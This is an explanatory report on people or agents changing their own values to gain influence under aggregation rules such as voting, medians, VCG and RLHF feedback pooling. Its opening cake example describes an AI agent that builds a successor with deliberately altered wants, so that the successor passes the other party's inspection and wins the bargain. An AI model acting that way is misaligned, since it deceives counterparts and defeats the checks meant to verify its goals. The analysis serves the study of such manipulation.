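# Changing one's own values to gain weight when values are aggregated

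## Values as inputs to a collective decision

When several people have to settle on one course of action, they need a way to turn their separate preferences into a single decision, such as a vote, a negotiation or a committee points system. Economists and philosophers have long studied such procedures, and artificial intelligence researchers have done so more recently. Much of their work concerns lying, because a person can often get a better result by stating false preferences than by being honest. People might also change the preferences themselves. Someone who really comes to want something more strongly, or stops caring for compromises, can answer every question honestly and may still tilt the decision.

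A small example about cake, from an online discussion in 2025 of how two artificial agents might merge into one, shows how a lie can turn into a change of this kind. A and B are bargaining over a cake. A says that it should get more because it becomes very angry without cake, which is false. The participants had been considering a way for an agent to prove what it wants, under the name of secure joint construction: A agrees to give way to a successor, both parties watch the construction of that successor and so know exactly which program it runs, and A then shuts down and hands over all its resources. B no longer has to take A's word for anything. But B has inspected only the successor, and nothing in the procedure compares the successor with the agent that it replaces. A can therefore arrange for a successor that really does become angry without cake. The successor passes inspection, holds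 the stronger bargaining position, and looks as though it had been the angry party all along. For A the manoeuvre is worth it if the extra cake outweighs the cost of having its goals altered. (One reply in the discussion was that each side should try to find out what the other had wanted earlier.)

Ngo, the AI researcher whose essay had started the discussion, described a related temptation in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*. He considered a merged agent that does not care which party gets the cake and so gives all of it to whichever is easier to supply. He thought that this would strongly encourage deception during bargaining, "including self-deception", since each party would want to overstate how hard it is to provide with cake. Presumably a party that looks hard to supply can ask for better terms before it agrees to merge. Self-deception falls somewhere between the lie and the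 successor. A party that has convinced itself that it is angry will pass a lie detector, but its wants have not changed, and an observer who could look directly at them would detect the deception. The same observer would find nothing wrong with A's successor.

### What a rule can read

An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that takes the values of several people and returns one decision. One example is majority voting. Another is a random ballot, which draws one ballot and enacts that voter's favourite option. A third scores each option for each person and picks the option with the highest total.

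Aggregation rules differ in what they count as a person's values. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a bypass, and one resident writes on the consultation form that the traffic noise is unbearable. That is her *reported* value. In fact the noise bothers her a little on summer evenings, and this mild dislike is her *actual* value, what she wants at the time the rule is applied. She has not considered that the bypass would take away the passing trade that keeps the local shop open. If she knew this and thought it over, she would oppose the road. That opposition is her *extrapolated* value, what she would want after idealised learning and reflection.

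Nearly every rule in use works on reports, because reports are what institutions can collect. But the resident's form overstates her complaint, and a rule that relies on such forms gives influence to the most skilful exaggerators at the expense of neighbours who answered honestly. Her form would have misled the council even if she had been sincere, because she had not thought about the shop. Reading people's actual values would correct the exaggeration, but correcting the oversight requires extrapolation. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, is based on this idea: an AI would act on what humanity's extrapolated wishes agree on.

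Finding out an agent's actual values is harder. Economists infer people's values from what they pay for and what they give up. A software agent could open its program to inspection, as in the cake example, but this helps only if the program explicitly states the agent's goals. A neural network contains no such statement that a reader could look up, so two agents built this way could exchange their complete code and still be unsure of each other's goals. A very capable AI might predict people's choices so well that it hardly needed to ask them. For most of what follows, we can assume that a rule has perfect access to actual values. The difficulty in the cake example remains even then, because the successor's anger is real.

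### Utility and its arbitrary scale

Measuring how far a change of values moves a decision requires a way to represent values. The standard way is a *utility function*, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes a person prefers. When choosing between gambles, the person prefers the one with the higher average number, with each outcome weighted by its probability. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive these numbers from choices between gambles.

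Suppose a couple, Ruth and Tom, are choosing a holiday. Ruth likes the sea best, a nearby lake second and staying at home least. We set her utility at 1 for the sea and 0 for home. To find her utility for the lake, we offer her a choice between the lake for certain and a lottery that gives her the sea with some probability and home otherwise, and we vary the probability until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the probability of the sea is 60 per cent, the lake has utility 0.6, which means that she values this compromise at 60 per cent of the way from her worst outcome to her best.

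The 0 and the 1, however, were arbitrary. Scoring the three holidays 0, 60 and 100 would describe her preferences equally well, and so would 5, 17 and 25. In each case the lake lies 60 per cent of the way from the lowest score to the highest, so the scores imply the same choices between gambles. In general, if *u* is a utility function for a person, then *au + b* is an equally good one for any positive number *a* and any number *b*, and the person's choices don't determine which to use.

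This is harmless until someone adds her numbers to another person's. Suppose Tom's values mirror hers, with 1 for home, 0.6 for the lake and 0 for the sea, and the couple chooses the option with the highest total.

| Scale | Sea | Lake | Home | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | Lake |
| Ruth's numbers tripled | 3 | 2.4 | 1 | Sea |
| Tom's numbers tripled | 1 | 2.4 | 3 | Home |

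Any of the three holidays can win, even though each person's preferences are the same in every row. The cake example is even more sensitive. If each party's utility is proportional to its share, an adding rule gives the whole cake to the party with more utility per slice, however small the difference. If the two parties have equal utility per slice, the rule ranks all divisions equally.

So a rule that adds utilities needs a convention for putting people on a common scale, called a *normalisation*. The convention in the first row sets everyone's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0. This gives a person who barely minds where she spends August the same range as one who cares a great deal. A designer who finds that unfair needs other evidence about who cares more, because each person's choices between gambles don't show how strongly she cares compared with anyone else. Other rules avoid the problem.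 Majority voting uses only the order in which people rank the options. The Nash bargaining solution picks the outcome with the largest product of gains over the *disagreement point* (what each party gets if bargaining fails). Tripling one person's utilities triples the product for every outcome, so the choice doesn't change.

### Ways of being hard to outweigh

A person's *weight* is how far his or her values move the decision. Several features of a person's values can affect it.

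*Intensity* is how strongly a person prefers one outcome over another, measured on whatever scale the rule uses. For example, two people share a bedroom, and one would mildly like the window open while the other cannot sleep with it shut. On a common scale of comfort, the gap between open and shut is much larger for the second person.

*Inflexibility* means placing little or no value on compromises, or preferring breakdown to them. If Ruth rated the lake at 0.1, she would prefer a lottery with only an 11 per cent chance of the sea. If she would rather stay at home than go to the lake, and staying at home is what happens when the couple fail to agree, she prefers breakdown to the compromise.

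*Fanatical values* give one aim overriding importance and treat partial success as nearly worthless. An example is a stamp collector who spends the family's savings on completing a set and sees ninety-nine stamps out of a hundred as hardly better than none. The term does not imply that the aim is bad.

Intensity and inflexibility affect Ruth's utilities differently, though they are easy to confuse because intense people are often stubborn. Greater intensity spreads all her utilities further apart, and a rule that rescales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 undoes this. Greater inflexibility lowers the utility of the lake relative to both the sea and home, which no rescaling can reverse.

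### Changing the report and changing the value

*Misreporting* is stating values one does not hold in order to change the decision. *Self-modification* here means deliberately changing one's actual values for the same purpose. A person's values before the change are the *original values*, and those after it are the *adopted values*.

Suppose Ruth wants to move the couple's choice from the lake to the sea. She could tell Tom that the lake is worth only 0.1 to her while still rating it at 0.6. Or she could make herself find lakes dreary, so that she really does rate the lake at 0.1. If the couple go by what she says, both have the same effect. The totals become 1 for the sea, 0.7 for the lake and 1 for home, so they toss a coin between the sea and home. If they can read her actual values, only the change of taste works.

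Whether the change benefits Ruth depends on which of her values are used to measure it. The coin gives her an even chance of the sea, worth 0.5. This is a loss by her original values, since she gave up a guaranteed lake worth 0.6, but a gain by her adopted values, which put the lake at only 0.1. Both assessments are correct, but the first bears on whether self-modification is tempting, because Ruth still holds her original values when she decides whether to go through with it. This report therefore measures gains and losses by original values unless it says otherwise. The example also shows that being harder to satisfy is not automatically an advantage. If Tom had cared a little more for the lake or had some liking for the sea, the result could have been different.

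### Commitment

Bargaining theorists knew that a person could gain by making his own position worse long before anyone applied the idea to AI. The classic treatment is in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling. In one of his examples, a house is worth 20,000 dollars to a buyer, who wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than 16,000. Saying so is useless, because any buyer would say it. Schelling's answer was to "make it true". The buyer signs an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000. Even a price of 16,001 would then cost him 21,001 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so he would rather walk away. A seller who understands this and has no better offer accepts 16,000. The buyer has given up the option of paying a little more without penalty, and he is 4,000 dollars better off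 than if he had paid the full value.

A *commitment* in this sense is a binding restriction on one's own later behaviour that changes what others do. It has to be visible. If a buyer bets that he won't pay more than a certain price for a house, and the seller never hears of the bet, the buyer only loses the house. The commitment also has to come first. If the seller has already bound himself not to go below 18,000 and the buyer then commits to a lower maximum, no sale can take place.

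Schelling considered another way of making the claim true. If the buyer wants the house because it is close to his business, he could move the business, and the house would then really be worth only 16,000 to him. Schelling dismissed this as unprofitable. The buyer would get his price, but the house would have lost what made it worth more to him. The bet works better because it changes what the buyer will agree to without changing why he wants the house. Similarly, a change of values that wins the larger slice helps the original person only if they would still have wanted that slice.

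In *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, Dai finds it puzzling that anyone who cares only about the real world, and thinks there is only one, would want to bind their later self, since the later self knows more. Anthony DiGiovanni answers in the same exchange with a well-known story about a stranded traveller. A driver will take the traveller to town only if the driver expects him to pay on arrival, from a cash machine. Once at the machine, the traveller has had his lift and would do better to keep the money, but before the lift he does better if the driver can foresee that he will pay. His later self has more information, but also a different incentive, because the driver has already made his decision. As Dai describes it, the binding could be a physical commitment or self-modification, and if the driver can see either one equally well, it makes no difference to him which the traveller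 uses.

Robert Frank, also an economist, argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that ordinary emotions serve this purpose. Suppose a man owns a 200-dollar briefcase and would lose 300 dollars in earnings by going to court to recover it from a thief. A thief will steal it if he knows the owner would coolly weigh the expense and let the matter drop, but not if he can tell that the owner would be outraged enough to go to court anyway. The owner's temper would cost him 100 dollars if someone tested it, but he benefits overall because people seldom test it.

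Such a temper helps only if others can recognise it. Frank replied that emotions show in a person's face, voice and record with others, and that these signs are hard, though not impossible, to fake. He did not suppose that the angry man had calculated his way into anger, whereas the party in the cake example changed its values by calculation and had the result confirmed by an inspection. An aggregation rule that uses people's actual values makes the same confirmation available to everyone. Schelling's buyer has to show the seller his contract, and Frank's owner has to look like a man who would sue, but someone who changes what he wants before such a rule is applied does not have to convince anybody.

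## Why a rule that cannot be lied to can still be manipulated

Suppose five trustees are choosing a site for a library. Two want the old mill and two want the market square. The fifth wants the park, with the square as her second choice and the mill last. The site with the most supporters wins, and the mill wins ties. If the fifth trustee votes honestly, the mill wins, so she does better by voting for the square. Now suppose a scanner replaces the ballot and reads what each trustee actually wants. She can no longer pretend, but if she can make herself like the square best, the scanner will detect three sincere supporters of the square, and she will avoid the mill just as she would have with a false vote.

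### When changing one's values is the same problem as lying

Let *f* be the aggregation rule, which turns everyone's values into an outcome. A person with original utility function *u* considers adopting values *v*. The change would cost her *c*(*v*), in units of her original utility. If other people's values stay as they are, she ends up with

*u*(*f*(*v*, others)) − *c*(*v*).

The rule works on *v*, but *u* still measures how good the outcome is. Someone who keeps *u* and reports *v* to a rule that relies on reports gets *u*(*f*(*v*, others)). Someone who changes her values from *u* to *v* gets the same, minus the cost of changing. If she can adopt any *v* at no cost, then for every profitable lie there is an equally profitable change of values. In that case *f* resists self-modification only if it is *strategy-proof*, which means that nobody can ever gain by misreporting.

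Strategy-proofness is still enough to protect a rule when changing one's values has drawbacks. No *v* leads to a better outcome than *u* by the standard of *u*, and the drawbacks only make the change less attractive. But strategy-proofness may not be necessary, because a rule that people could gain by lying to may be safe if it uses their actual values, provided that the drawbacks of changing those values outweigh the gain.

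In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study how to combine many people's preferences about the behaviour of an AI system. Building on a result from 1990, they show that a procedure is strategy-proof exactly when the other participants' reports determine a menu of options for each person and she gets whichever option she likes best. This helps explain why strategy-proof rules are safe. A person who changes her values still faces the same menu. She may pick a different option, but by her original values it can't be better than the one she would have picked before.

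### How few rules are strategy-proof

Allan Gibbard, a philosopher, and Mark Satterthwaite, an economist, proved separately in the 1970s that very few voting rules pass this test. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) restates their theorem for people who design learning systems. The theorem applies to rules that involve no payments and are deterministic, meaning that the same values always produce the same outcome. It also assumes that at least three outcomes can win and that people may rank them in any order. Under these conditions, a strategy-proof rule must be a dictatorship, in which one particular person's favourite always wins.

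Therefore, under every non-dictatorial rule of this kind, there is at least one situation in which somebody would gain by adopting different values, if she could do so freely. More accurate mind-reading would not prevent this. Collecting more detail about people's preferences would not prevent it either, because Gibbard's version of the theorem also covers procedures in which people give scores instead of rankings.

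The theorem doesn't establish how often these situations arise or whether anyone would notice one. The fifth trustee could gain only because the other two camps were equally large, and she had to know that they were. If three trustees had wanted the mill and one the square, changing her values would have achieved nothing. With only two sites on the list, a majority vote would have given nobody a reason to change their values.

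### Leaving the decision to chance

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) presents randomisation as one way to rule out manipulation. But Gibbard showed in 1977 that if voters rank three or more outcomes and may hold any ranking, and an outcome that everyone ranks first is certain to win, the only strategy-proof rules are *random dictatorships*. These are the random ballot and variants of it in which some voters are more likely to be drawn than others.

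You gain nothing by changing your values under such a rule. Your weight is your chance of being picked in the lottery, and changing your values can't alter it. Your values matter only if you are picked, and then you want them to still rank your original favourite first.

A random dictatorship gains this security by giving up compromise. Ruth and Tom, the couple choosing a holiday, would toss a coin between the sea and staying at home. The toss is worth 0.5 to each of them, although both rate the lake at 0.6. The rule also ignores how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, in the worst case, it can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total utility. This happens when a few people feel strongly about something that a large majority weakly opposes. When the researchers tested the rule on real choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution,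 trolley problems and chatbot responses, it lost only a limited part of the achievable total, because the data did not contain such conflicts.

### Averages and medians

Many decisions are about amounts, and people's preferences over amounts often follow a regular pattern that a rule can use. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla own a café and have to decide what share of the year's profit to reinvest. Anna's ideal share is 0.2, Ben's is 0.5 and Carla's is 0.9, and each likes a share less the further it is from their ideal.

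If the rule averages their ideal points, the share is 0.533. Carla wants a higher share, and she can raise the average to 0.567 by coming to want all the profit reinvested. Anna could instead lower it to 0.467 by coming to want nothing reinvested. Ben finds 0.533 slightly too high, and he can get the share he originally wanted by moving his ideal point to 0.4.

If all three can change freely, they end up at 0, 0.5 and 1, and the share is 0.5, which is Ben's original ideal. Anna would still like a lower share and Carla a higher one, but they have reached the ends of the scale. This is the only equilibrium, because in any other combination at least one of them would gain by moving.

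| | Ideal points | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.533 | 0.5 |
| Only Carla changes | 0.2, 0.5, 1 | 0.567 | 0.5 |
| Equilibrium under averaging | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The decision has barely moved, while the distance between Anna's and Carla's ideals has grown from 0.7 to 1. If they had lied, only their reported disagreement would have grown, but Anna now really does want nothing reinvested. By her original values she has gained a little, since 0.5 is closer to 0.2 than 0.533 is, but the share is further from her new ideal than it was from her old one. Carla has lost a little by her original values, and would lose more by returning to 0.9 alone, because the share would fall to 0.467. The decision moved so little partly because of the numbers in this example. With original ideals of 0.6, 0.65 and 1, the share would drop from 0.75 to 0.65.

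With the median, which is the middle ideal point, none of them has a reason to change. The median is Ben's ideal, 0.5, from the start. Carla can move anywhere above Ben without affecting it, and moving below him would lower it, away from what she wants. Anna likewise can't move it closer to what she wants, and Ben already has his ideal.

Economists call preferences like these *single-peaked*. *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (2022) restates a result that Hervé Moulin proved for such preferences in 1980. Among rules that use only people's ideal points, treat everyone alike and can produce any outcome, the strategy-proof ones are exactly the median voter schemes. Such a scheme adds fixed ballots to the real ones, one fewer than the number of people, and takes the median of them all. With fixed ballots at 0 and 1, the café gets the ordinary median of the three ideal points.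 With both at 0, it gets the lowest.

The protection depends on the shape of the *original* preferences. Suppose Carla likes 0.9 best but prefers 0.2 to 0.5, because she thinks a half-hearted investment is the worst kind. She can gain by coming to want nothing reinvested, because this moves the median from 0.5 to 0.2. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) reports that the median is among the most manipulable rules in its family when rules are compared by which preferences ever make manipulation profitable. But manipulating it safely takes a lot of information. With an odd number of people *n*, the manipulator has to know the ideal points of at least (*n* + 1)/2 others, so Carla needs to know both of her partners', and someone in a group of 101 would need to know 51. Among the rules in the family that treat people alike and respect unanimity, none requires more.

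### Where a change of values differs from a lie

So far, the partners have been able to change their values without effort. Under averaging, each step that Carla takes moves the outcome by only a third of a step, so she will stay where she is if the burden of taking a step is more than a third of the benefit of moving the outcome a full step. In a group of *n* people, the fraction is 1/*n*. In a country of fifty million, a citizen would change her values to shift the average only if changing were almost effortless, whereas lying on a form takes no more effort than telling the truth. Even without strategy-proofness, then, a rule that reads people's actual values could prevent much of the manipulation that is possible when people report their own. How much it would prevent depends on how hard people find such changes in practice, which is an empirical question for later.

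People may also have only partial control over their values, whereas a liar can report any number and revise it until the deadline. Carla may be able to talk herself from 0.9 to 0.95 and no further. Ben's task is harder because he has to hit a specific value. If he aims for 0.4 and overshoots to 0.2, the average falls to 0.433, which is further from his original ideal than the 0.533 he was trying to improve.

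The largest difference from lying comes after the decision, because a self-modifier goes on acting on her new values, which a liar never adopted. Carla, who now wants every penny reinvested, may also put her own savings into the café and cancel her holiday, neither of which she would originally have wanted. The formula *u*(*f*(*v*, others)) − *c*(*v*) leaves out what these later choices lose by the standard of *u*, which we would also have to subtract. In choices that concern only her, this loss can't be negative, since a person guided by *u* would choose at least as well by *u*. (When other people react to what she has become, the new values may bring further gains, as with Frank's hot-tempered briefcase owner.) The loss is likely to be greatest when the rule hands out money or power for people to use as they see fit, because the winner then uses the prize for her adopted aims.

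Carla might plan to change back once the decision is final. The essay *Coalitional agency*, discussing AI systems that protect their goals, points out that changing one's goals may occasionally be useful, but that afterwards one will never want to return to the old ones. Carla would therefore need an arrangement that restores her old values whether or not she still wants them. If the rule used extrapolated values, her change would also have to survive reflection.

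### Which values measure the gain

So far we have judged the outcome by the person's original values. If we judge by adopted values instead, the person chooses *v* to make *v*(*f*(*v*, others)) as high as possible, and the advice changes. Suppose Anna and Ben stay at 0.2 and 0.5, and Carla wants to be as satisfied as possible with the outcome by whatever values she then holds. She should move her ideal point to 0.35. The average of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.35 is 0.35, so the café reinvests the share she has come to want. By her original values, this is worse than doing nothing, because the outcome is 0.55 away from her original ideal instead of 0.367.

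An even simpler solution would be to become someone who is delighted with any outcome. Judged by *v*, no solution could be better. But utility scales are arbitrary, so a change from 0.6 on the old scale to 1 on the new one need not mean that anything has improved.

If we judged outcomes by people's adopted values, we would therefore predict that people facing an aggregation rule become easygoing, and we would miss the temptation to become demanding. What a decision-maker owes people after their values change is a separate question.

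### Rules with payments

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not cover rules that charge people. The best-known of these is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which picks the option with the highest total value in money and charges each person for the loss their presence causes the others.

Suppose the café can afford either a terrace or a new oven. The terrace is worth 300 dollars to Anna, while the oven is worth 200 to Ben and 150 to Carla, so the oven wins by 350 to 300. If Anna comes to value the terrace at 400, the terrace wins. Ben and Carla lose the 350 they would have had from the oven, so Anna has to pay 350 (to an outsider, since a refund to the partners could upset the incentives). By her original values, she has paid 350 dollars for something worth 300. Because the mechanism is strategy-proof, no change in her valuation would leave her better off by her original values.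 This is true even if she stops caring about money, because the payment is still a loss by those values.

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2025) extends the idea to people who can't put a figure on their preferences. One of its cases is an electricity grid that pays households to shift their heating or laundry to other hours. The planner asks each household to compare pairs of schedules, estimates its costs from the answers and computes VCG payments from the estimates. The most a household can gain by answering strategically shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions. By the equivalence, the same bound applies to a household that trains itself to dislike doing laundry late, if we measure its gain by the costs it had before the change.

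Economists have also studied people who change their valuations before a mechanism runs, but in most of this work the change is an *investment* whose benefits the person goes on to enjoy. Suppose Anna can take a course in outdoor catering, after which the terrace really will bring her 400 dollars. If the course costs 30, she gets 400 − 350 − 30 = 20 and should take it. The group as a whole gains too, because the terrace is worth 370 after paying for the course, while the oven is worth 350. If the course cost 70, taking it would leave both Anna and the group as a whole 20 dollars worse off. Hatfield, Kojima and Kominers (2015), in *Strategy-Proofness, Investment Efficiency, and Marginal Returns*, prove the general result that a mechanism that always picks the efficient outcome leads people to invest efficiently beforehand if and only if it is strategy-proof.

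The two versions of Anna change the same number by the same amount but get opposite results, because the caterer measures her gain by her new valuation and the self-modifier by her old one. If the self-modifier also measured her gain by her new values, she would look like an investor, and VCG would no longer discourage her. A designer who accepted that measure would have to count a cheap way of making people adore terraces as an efficient investment. *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* (2023) is closer to the case of self-modification. In its model, people can pay to change the characteristics on which an allocator bases its decision, but doing so does not change how much they value the good.

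Incentives to invest can fail even when the investment would produce a real gain. Kominers (2022) and his co-authors studied truthful mechanisms that approximate the best allocation because finding it exactly would take too long. With this approximation, the price a bidder pays generally differs from the bidder's effect on the others. Some of these mechanisms come arbitrarily close to the best allocation when valuations are fixed, but can guarantee nothing when bidders may invest first. For one standard allocation problem, the full paper by Akbarpour, Kominers and colleagues also provides fast algorithms with guarantees close to 100 per cent in both cases.

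All these results assume that each participant has a true valuation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that agents built from language models do not, since the same model may rank the same options differently under two different prompts. Its theorem states that under any payment scheme, some assignment of prompts makes truthful reporting a losing strategy. It is unclear which of such an agent's values should count as the original ones. The ordinary guarantee could still apply to a person who chooses the prompt and pays the bill, because that person's valuation does not change with the prompt.

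### Human feedback for AI systems

Chatbot developers already aggregate values on a large scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses. Developers fit a model to these comparisons, then train the chatbot to produce responses that the model scores highly. When the annotators disagree, the fitted model is an aggregation rule, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* observes, so the impossibility theorem is relevant to it. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) mentions two possible motives, influence over the result and higher pay.

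*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two existing methods are not strategy-proof. One of its examples has two annotators and two responses. Suppose the first annotator cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on each quality, while response B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. The annotators' utilities add up to 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so the system learns to give A, which is worth 0.5 to the first annotator. If she instead answers as though she dislikes warmth as much as she likes brevity, her apparent utility for A drops to 0. The totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, and she gets B, which is worth 0.75 to her. If she had made herself dislike warmth that much, she could have got the same result with honest answers.

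Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with *k* annotators, any strategy-proof method, meaning one in which no annotator can gain by misreporting, achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total in the worst case. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a method must either follow one annotator, whose wishes may conflict with everyone else's, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be nearly worthless. The paper therefore proposes an approximately strategy-proof method that estimates each annotator's values separately, takes the median for each quality, and picks the behaviour that does best on a cautious reading of the result. The possible gain from misreporting shrinks as each annotator makes more comparisons. The method assumes that the system can vary each quality independently, so that, for example, a response could be as brief as one likes at any level of warmth.

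Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about ordinary RLHF. They find that pooling everyone's answers has the same average effect as following a randomly chosen annotator on each question, if the training questions resemble those the system receives in use. In their model, people with weak preferences answer inconsistently. An annotator who slightly prefers brevity might choose the shorter response 60 per cent of the time, and she would have more influence if she chose it every time. Coming to care more about brevity would also increase her influence. When all annotators answer with complete consistency, this advantage disappears and pooled training becomes strategy-proof. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a method that limits manipulation but does not rule it out.

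These results cover self-modification only in part. In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, each annotator has fixed true preferences and is honest if her answers follow them. An annotator who has made herself dislike warmth has new true preferences, so her answers count as honest. The limit on gains still applies to her, because the change can't bring her more, by her original values, than the corresponding lie would have. But the guarantee that the system will serve the annotators well refers to the preferences they hold while answering. If several of them had changed together, or someone had paid one of them to change, the limit would not show that the change was unprofitable, since it covers one annotator at a time and counts only her gains from the system's behaviour. The method would then train the system on the adopted values as though the annotators had always held them.

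## Gaining weight by wanting something more intensely

An annotator who comes to care more about brevity gains influence over a chatbot, even though nobody decided that stronger preferences should count for more. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) observes that when annotators disagree, a developer who fits a single model to their judgments implicitly trades their values off against each other. Other rules openly add up the strength of people's preferences, which makes it easier to work out what a person gains by wanting something more.

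### Adding up utilities as they stand

The simplest such rule adds everyone's utilities without rescaling them and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose the 21 members of a village hall are choosing between a piano and a stove. Mira prefers the piano by 1 unit, and the other twenty prefer the stove by 2 units each, so the stove wins by 40 to 1. If Mira's utilities were 41 times as large, she would get the piano. In general, multiplying a person's utilities by *k* changes the decision from *y* to *x* once *k* times her preference for *x* over *y* exceeds the others' combined preference for *y* over *x*. Some value of *k* is always large enough, so her weight has no upper limit.

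Multiplying utilities leaves a person's choices unchanged, so Mira would not go on to make decisions that she would originally have regretted. But this also makes it hard to say what has changed. The multiplication means something only if the scale measures more than choice, such as how much pleasure or distress she feels. Mira would then have to become someone who feels everything 41 times as strongly. A program that stores its goals as a list of numbers could just multiply the numbers and behave exactly as before. Aziz (2019) notes in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* that when a rule of this kind divides up goods, an agent who reports the highest utility for every item gets every item.

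Robert Nozick's *utility monster*, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known example of unlimited weight. The monster gains far more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. Nozick meant it as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, because the theory seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster. Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that such a being is scarcely possible, since its life would have to be worth more than billions of other lives. His reply is less reassuring about self-modification, because a person can sway a local decision without outweighing humanity. Mira could outweigh twenty people on the choice of equipment for the village hall because each of them cared only a little.

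One way to fix the scale is to treat a dollar as worth the same to everyone, so that a person's preference for the piano counts as the amount she would pay for it. Multiplying the strength of all her preferences then gains her no weight, because the dollar's value to her goes up along with the piano's. But she can still gain weight by caring less about money. If a dollar comes to matter half as much to her, her preference for the piano counts double. If people have to pay, as under the VCG mechanism, she loses by her original values when she gains influence this way, but if the rule uses dollars only as a unit of measurement, she pays nothing.

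### Giving everyone the same range

*Range normalisation* sets everyone's worst option at 0 and their best at 1 before adding utilities. The resulting rule is also called relative utilitarianism, which *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) credits to Dhillon and Mertens (1999). If Mira multiplies her utilities by 41, the rescaling divides them by 41 again. Aziz also argues that normalising is fair because if each voter has a utility of 1 to spread over the options, everyone has something like one vote.

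With only two options, everyone values one at 1 and the other at 0, so the rule amounts to a majority vote and nobody can gain by changing their values. With three or more, people can change how they value the options between their best and worst. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* gives an example in which one person values three options at 1, 1/2 and 0, and another values them at 1/3, 1 and 0. The second option wins by 3/2 to 4/3. If the first person valued the second option at 0 instead, her favourite, the first option, would win by 4/3 to 1. Both people would still rank these two options as before.

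The other person may be able to do the same. Suppose Ann and Bob are choosing among four options. Ann likes A best and Bob likes B best. M1 and M2 are compromises, one closer to what Ann wants and the other to what Bob wants. A fair coin breaks ties.

| | A | M1 | M2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

M1 and M2 tie, so each person can expect 0.75, halfway between 0.9 and 0.6. If Ann comes to value M2 at 0, its total drops to 0.9 and M1 wins, giving Ann 0.9 and Bob 0.6. If Bob also comes to value M1 at 0, both compromises total 0.9, less than the 1 that A and B each have. The coin now decides between A and B, and each person can expect 0.5. The next table gives the results in original values, with Ann's first.

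| | Bob unchanged | Bob values M1 at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann unchanged | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.6, 0.9 |
| Ann values M2 at 0 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Each of them gains by changing if the other does not. But once Ann has changed, Bob gets 0.6 by keeping his values and only 0.5 by changing too. Each therefore has a reason to change first. A random dictatorship, which is strategy-proof, would toss a coin between A and B from the start and also give each of them 0.5. In this example, adding range-normalised utilities is never worse for either of them than random dictatorship, and it is better for both unless both change.

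Ann could have broken the tie by lowering M2 only to 0.55, but Bob could then have brought M2 back into the lead by lowering M1 to 0.5. When Ann values M2 at 0, M2's total is below A's, so lowering M1 no longer helps Bob.

Her gain also depended on giving up only one of the compromises. If she had become fanatical about A and valued everything else at 0, the totals would have been 1 for A, 0.6 for M1, 0.9 for M2 and 1 for B. The result would have been a coin toss between A and B, worth 0.5 to her, less than the 0.75 she started with.

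Ann gained from her change partly because she knew what Bob wanted. If Bob had valued M1 at 0, M2 would have won, giving Ann 0.6, and turning against M2 would have reduced this to 0.5. *It's Not All Black and White* (Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao, 2025) measures how much information this kind of manipulation requires by counting how many other people's reports someone has to know before she can find a lie that might help her and cannot hurt her. The count is one for a rule that scales everyone's values to the same total and then gives each item to whoever values it most.

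Suppose several siblings are dividing their parents' belongings. Each spreads 100 points over the items, and each item goes to whoever gives it the most points. Ann would put 40 points on the piano, but she knows that one brother will put 60 on it. She loses nothing by moving her 40 points to other items, and she may win one of them. She would get the same result if she stopped wanting the piano and came to want the other items correspondingly more.

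### When extreme options set the scale

Range normalisation sets each person's scale using only their best and worst options. Suppose the village hall needs painting, and the options include green, blue and demolishing the building. Cora values green at 100, blue at 99 and demolition at 0. After normalisation, her preference for green over blue counts as 0.01. If she came to think blue as bad as demolition, that preference would count as 1, giving her a hundred times as much weight in the choice of colour. The change is unlikely to harm her as long as everyone else still objects strongly to demolition.

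In a discussion of *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, a participant similarly objected that range normalisation gives overwhelming weight to moral theories that happen to attach no importance to bad events. Armstrong was writing about *moral uncertainty*, the problem of how to act when unsure which moral theory is correct. This resembles the problem of combining several people's values, with theories in place of people and the decision-maker's confidence in each theory in place of the number of its supporters.

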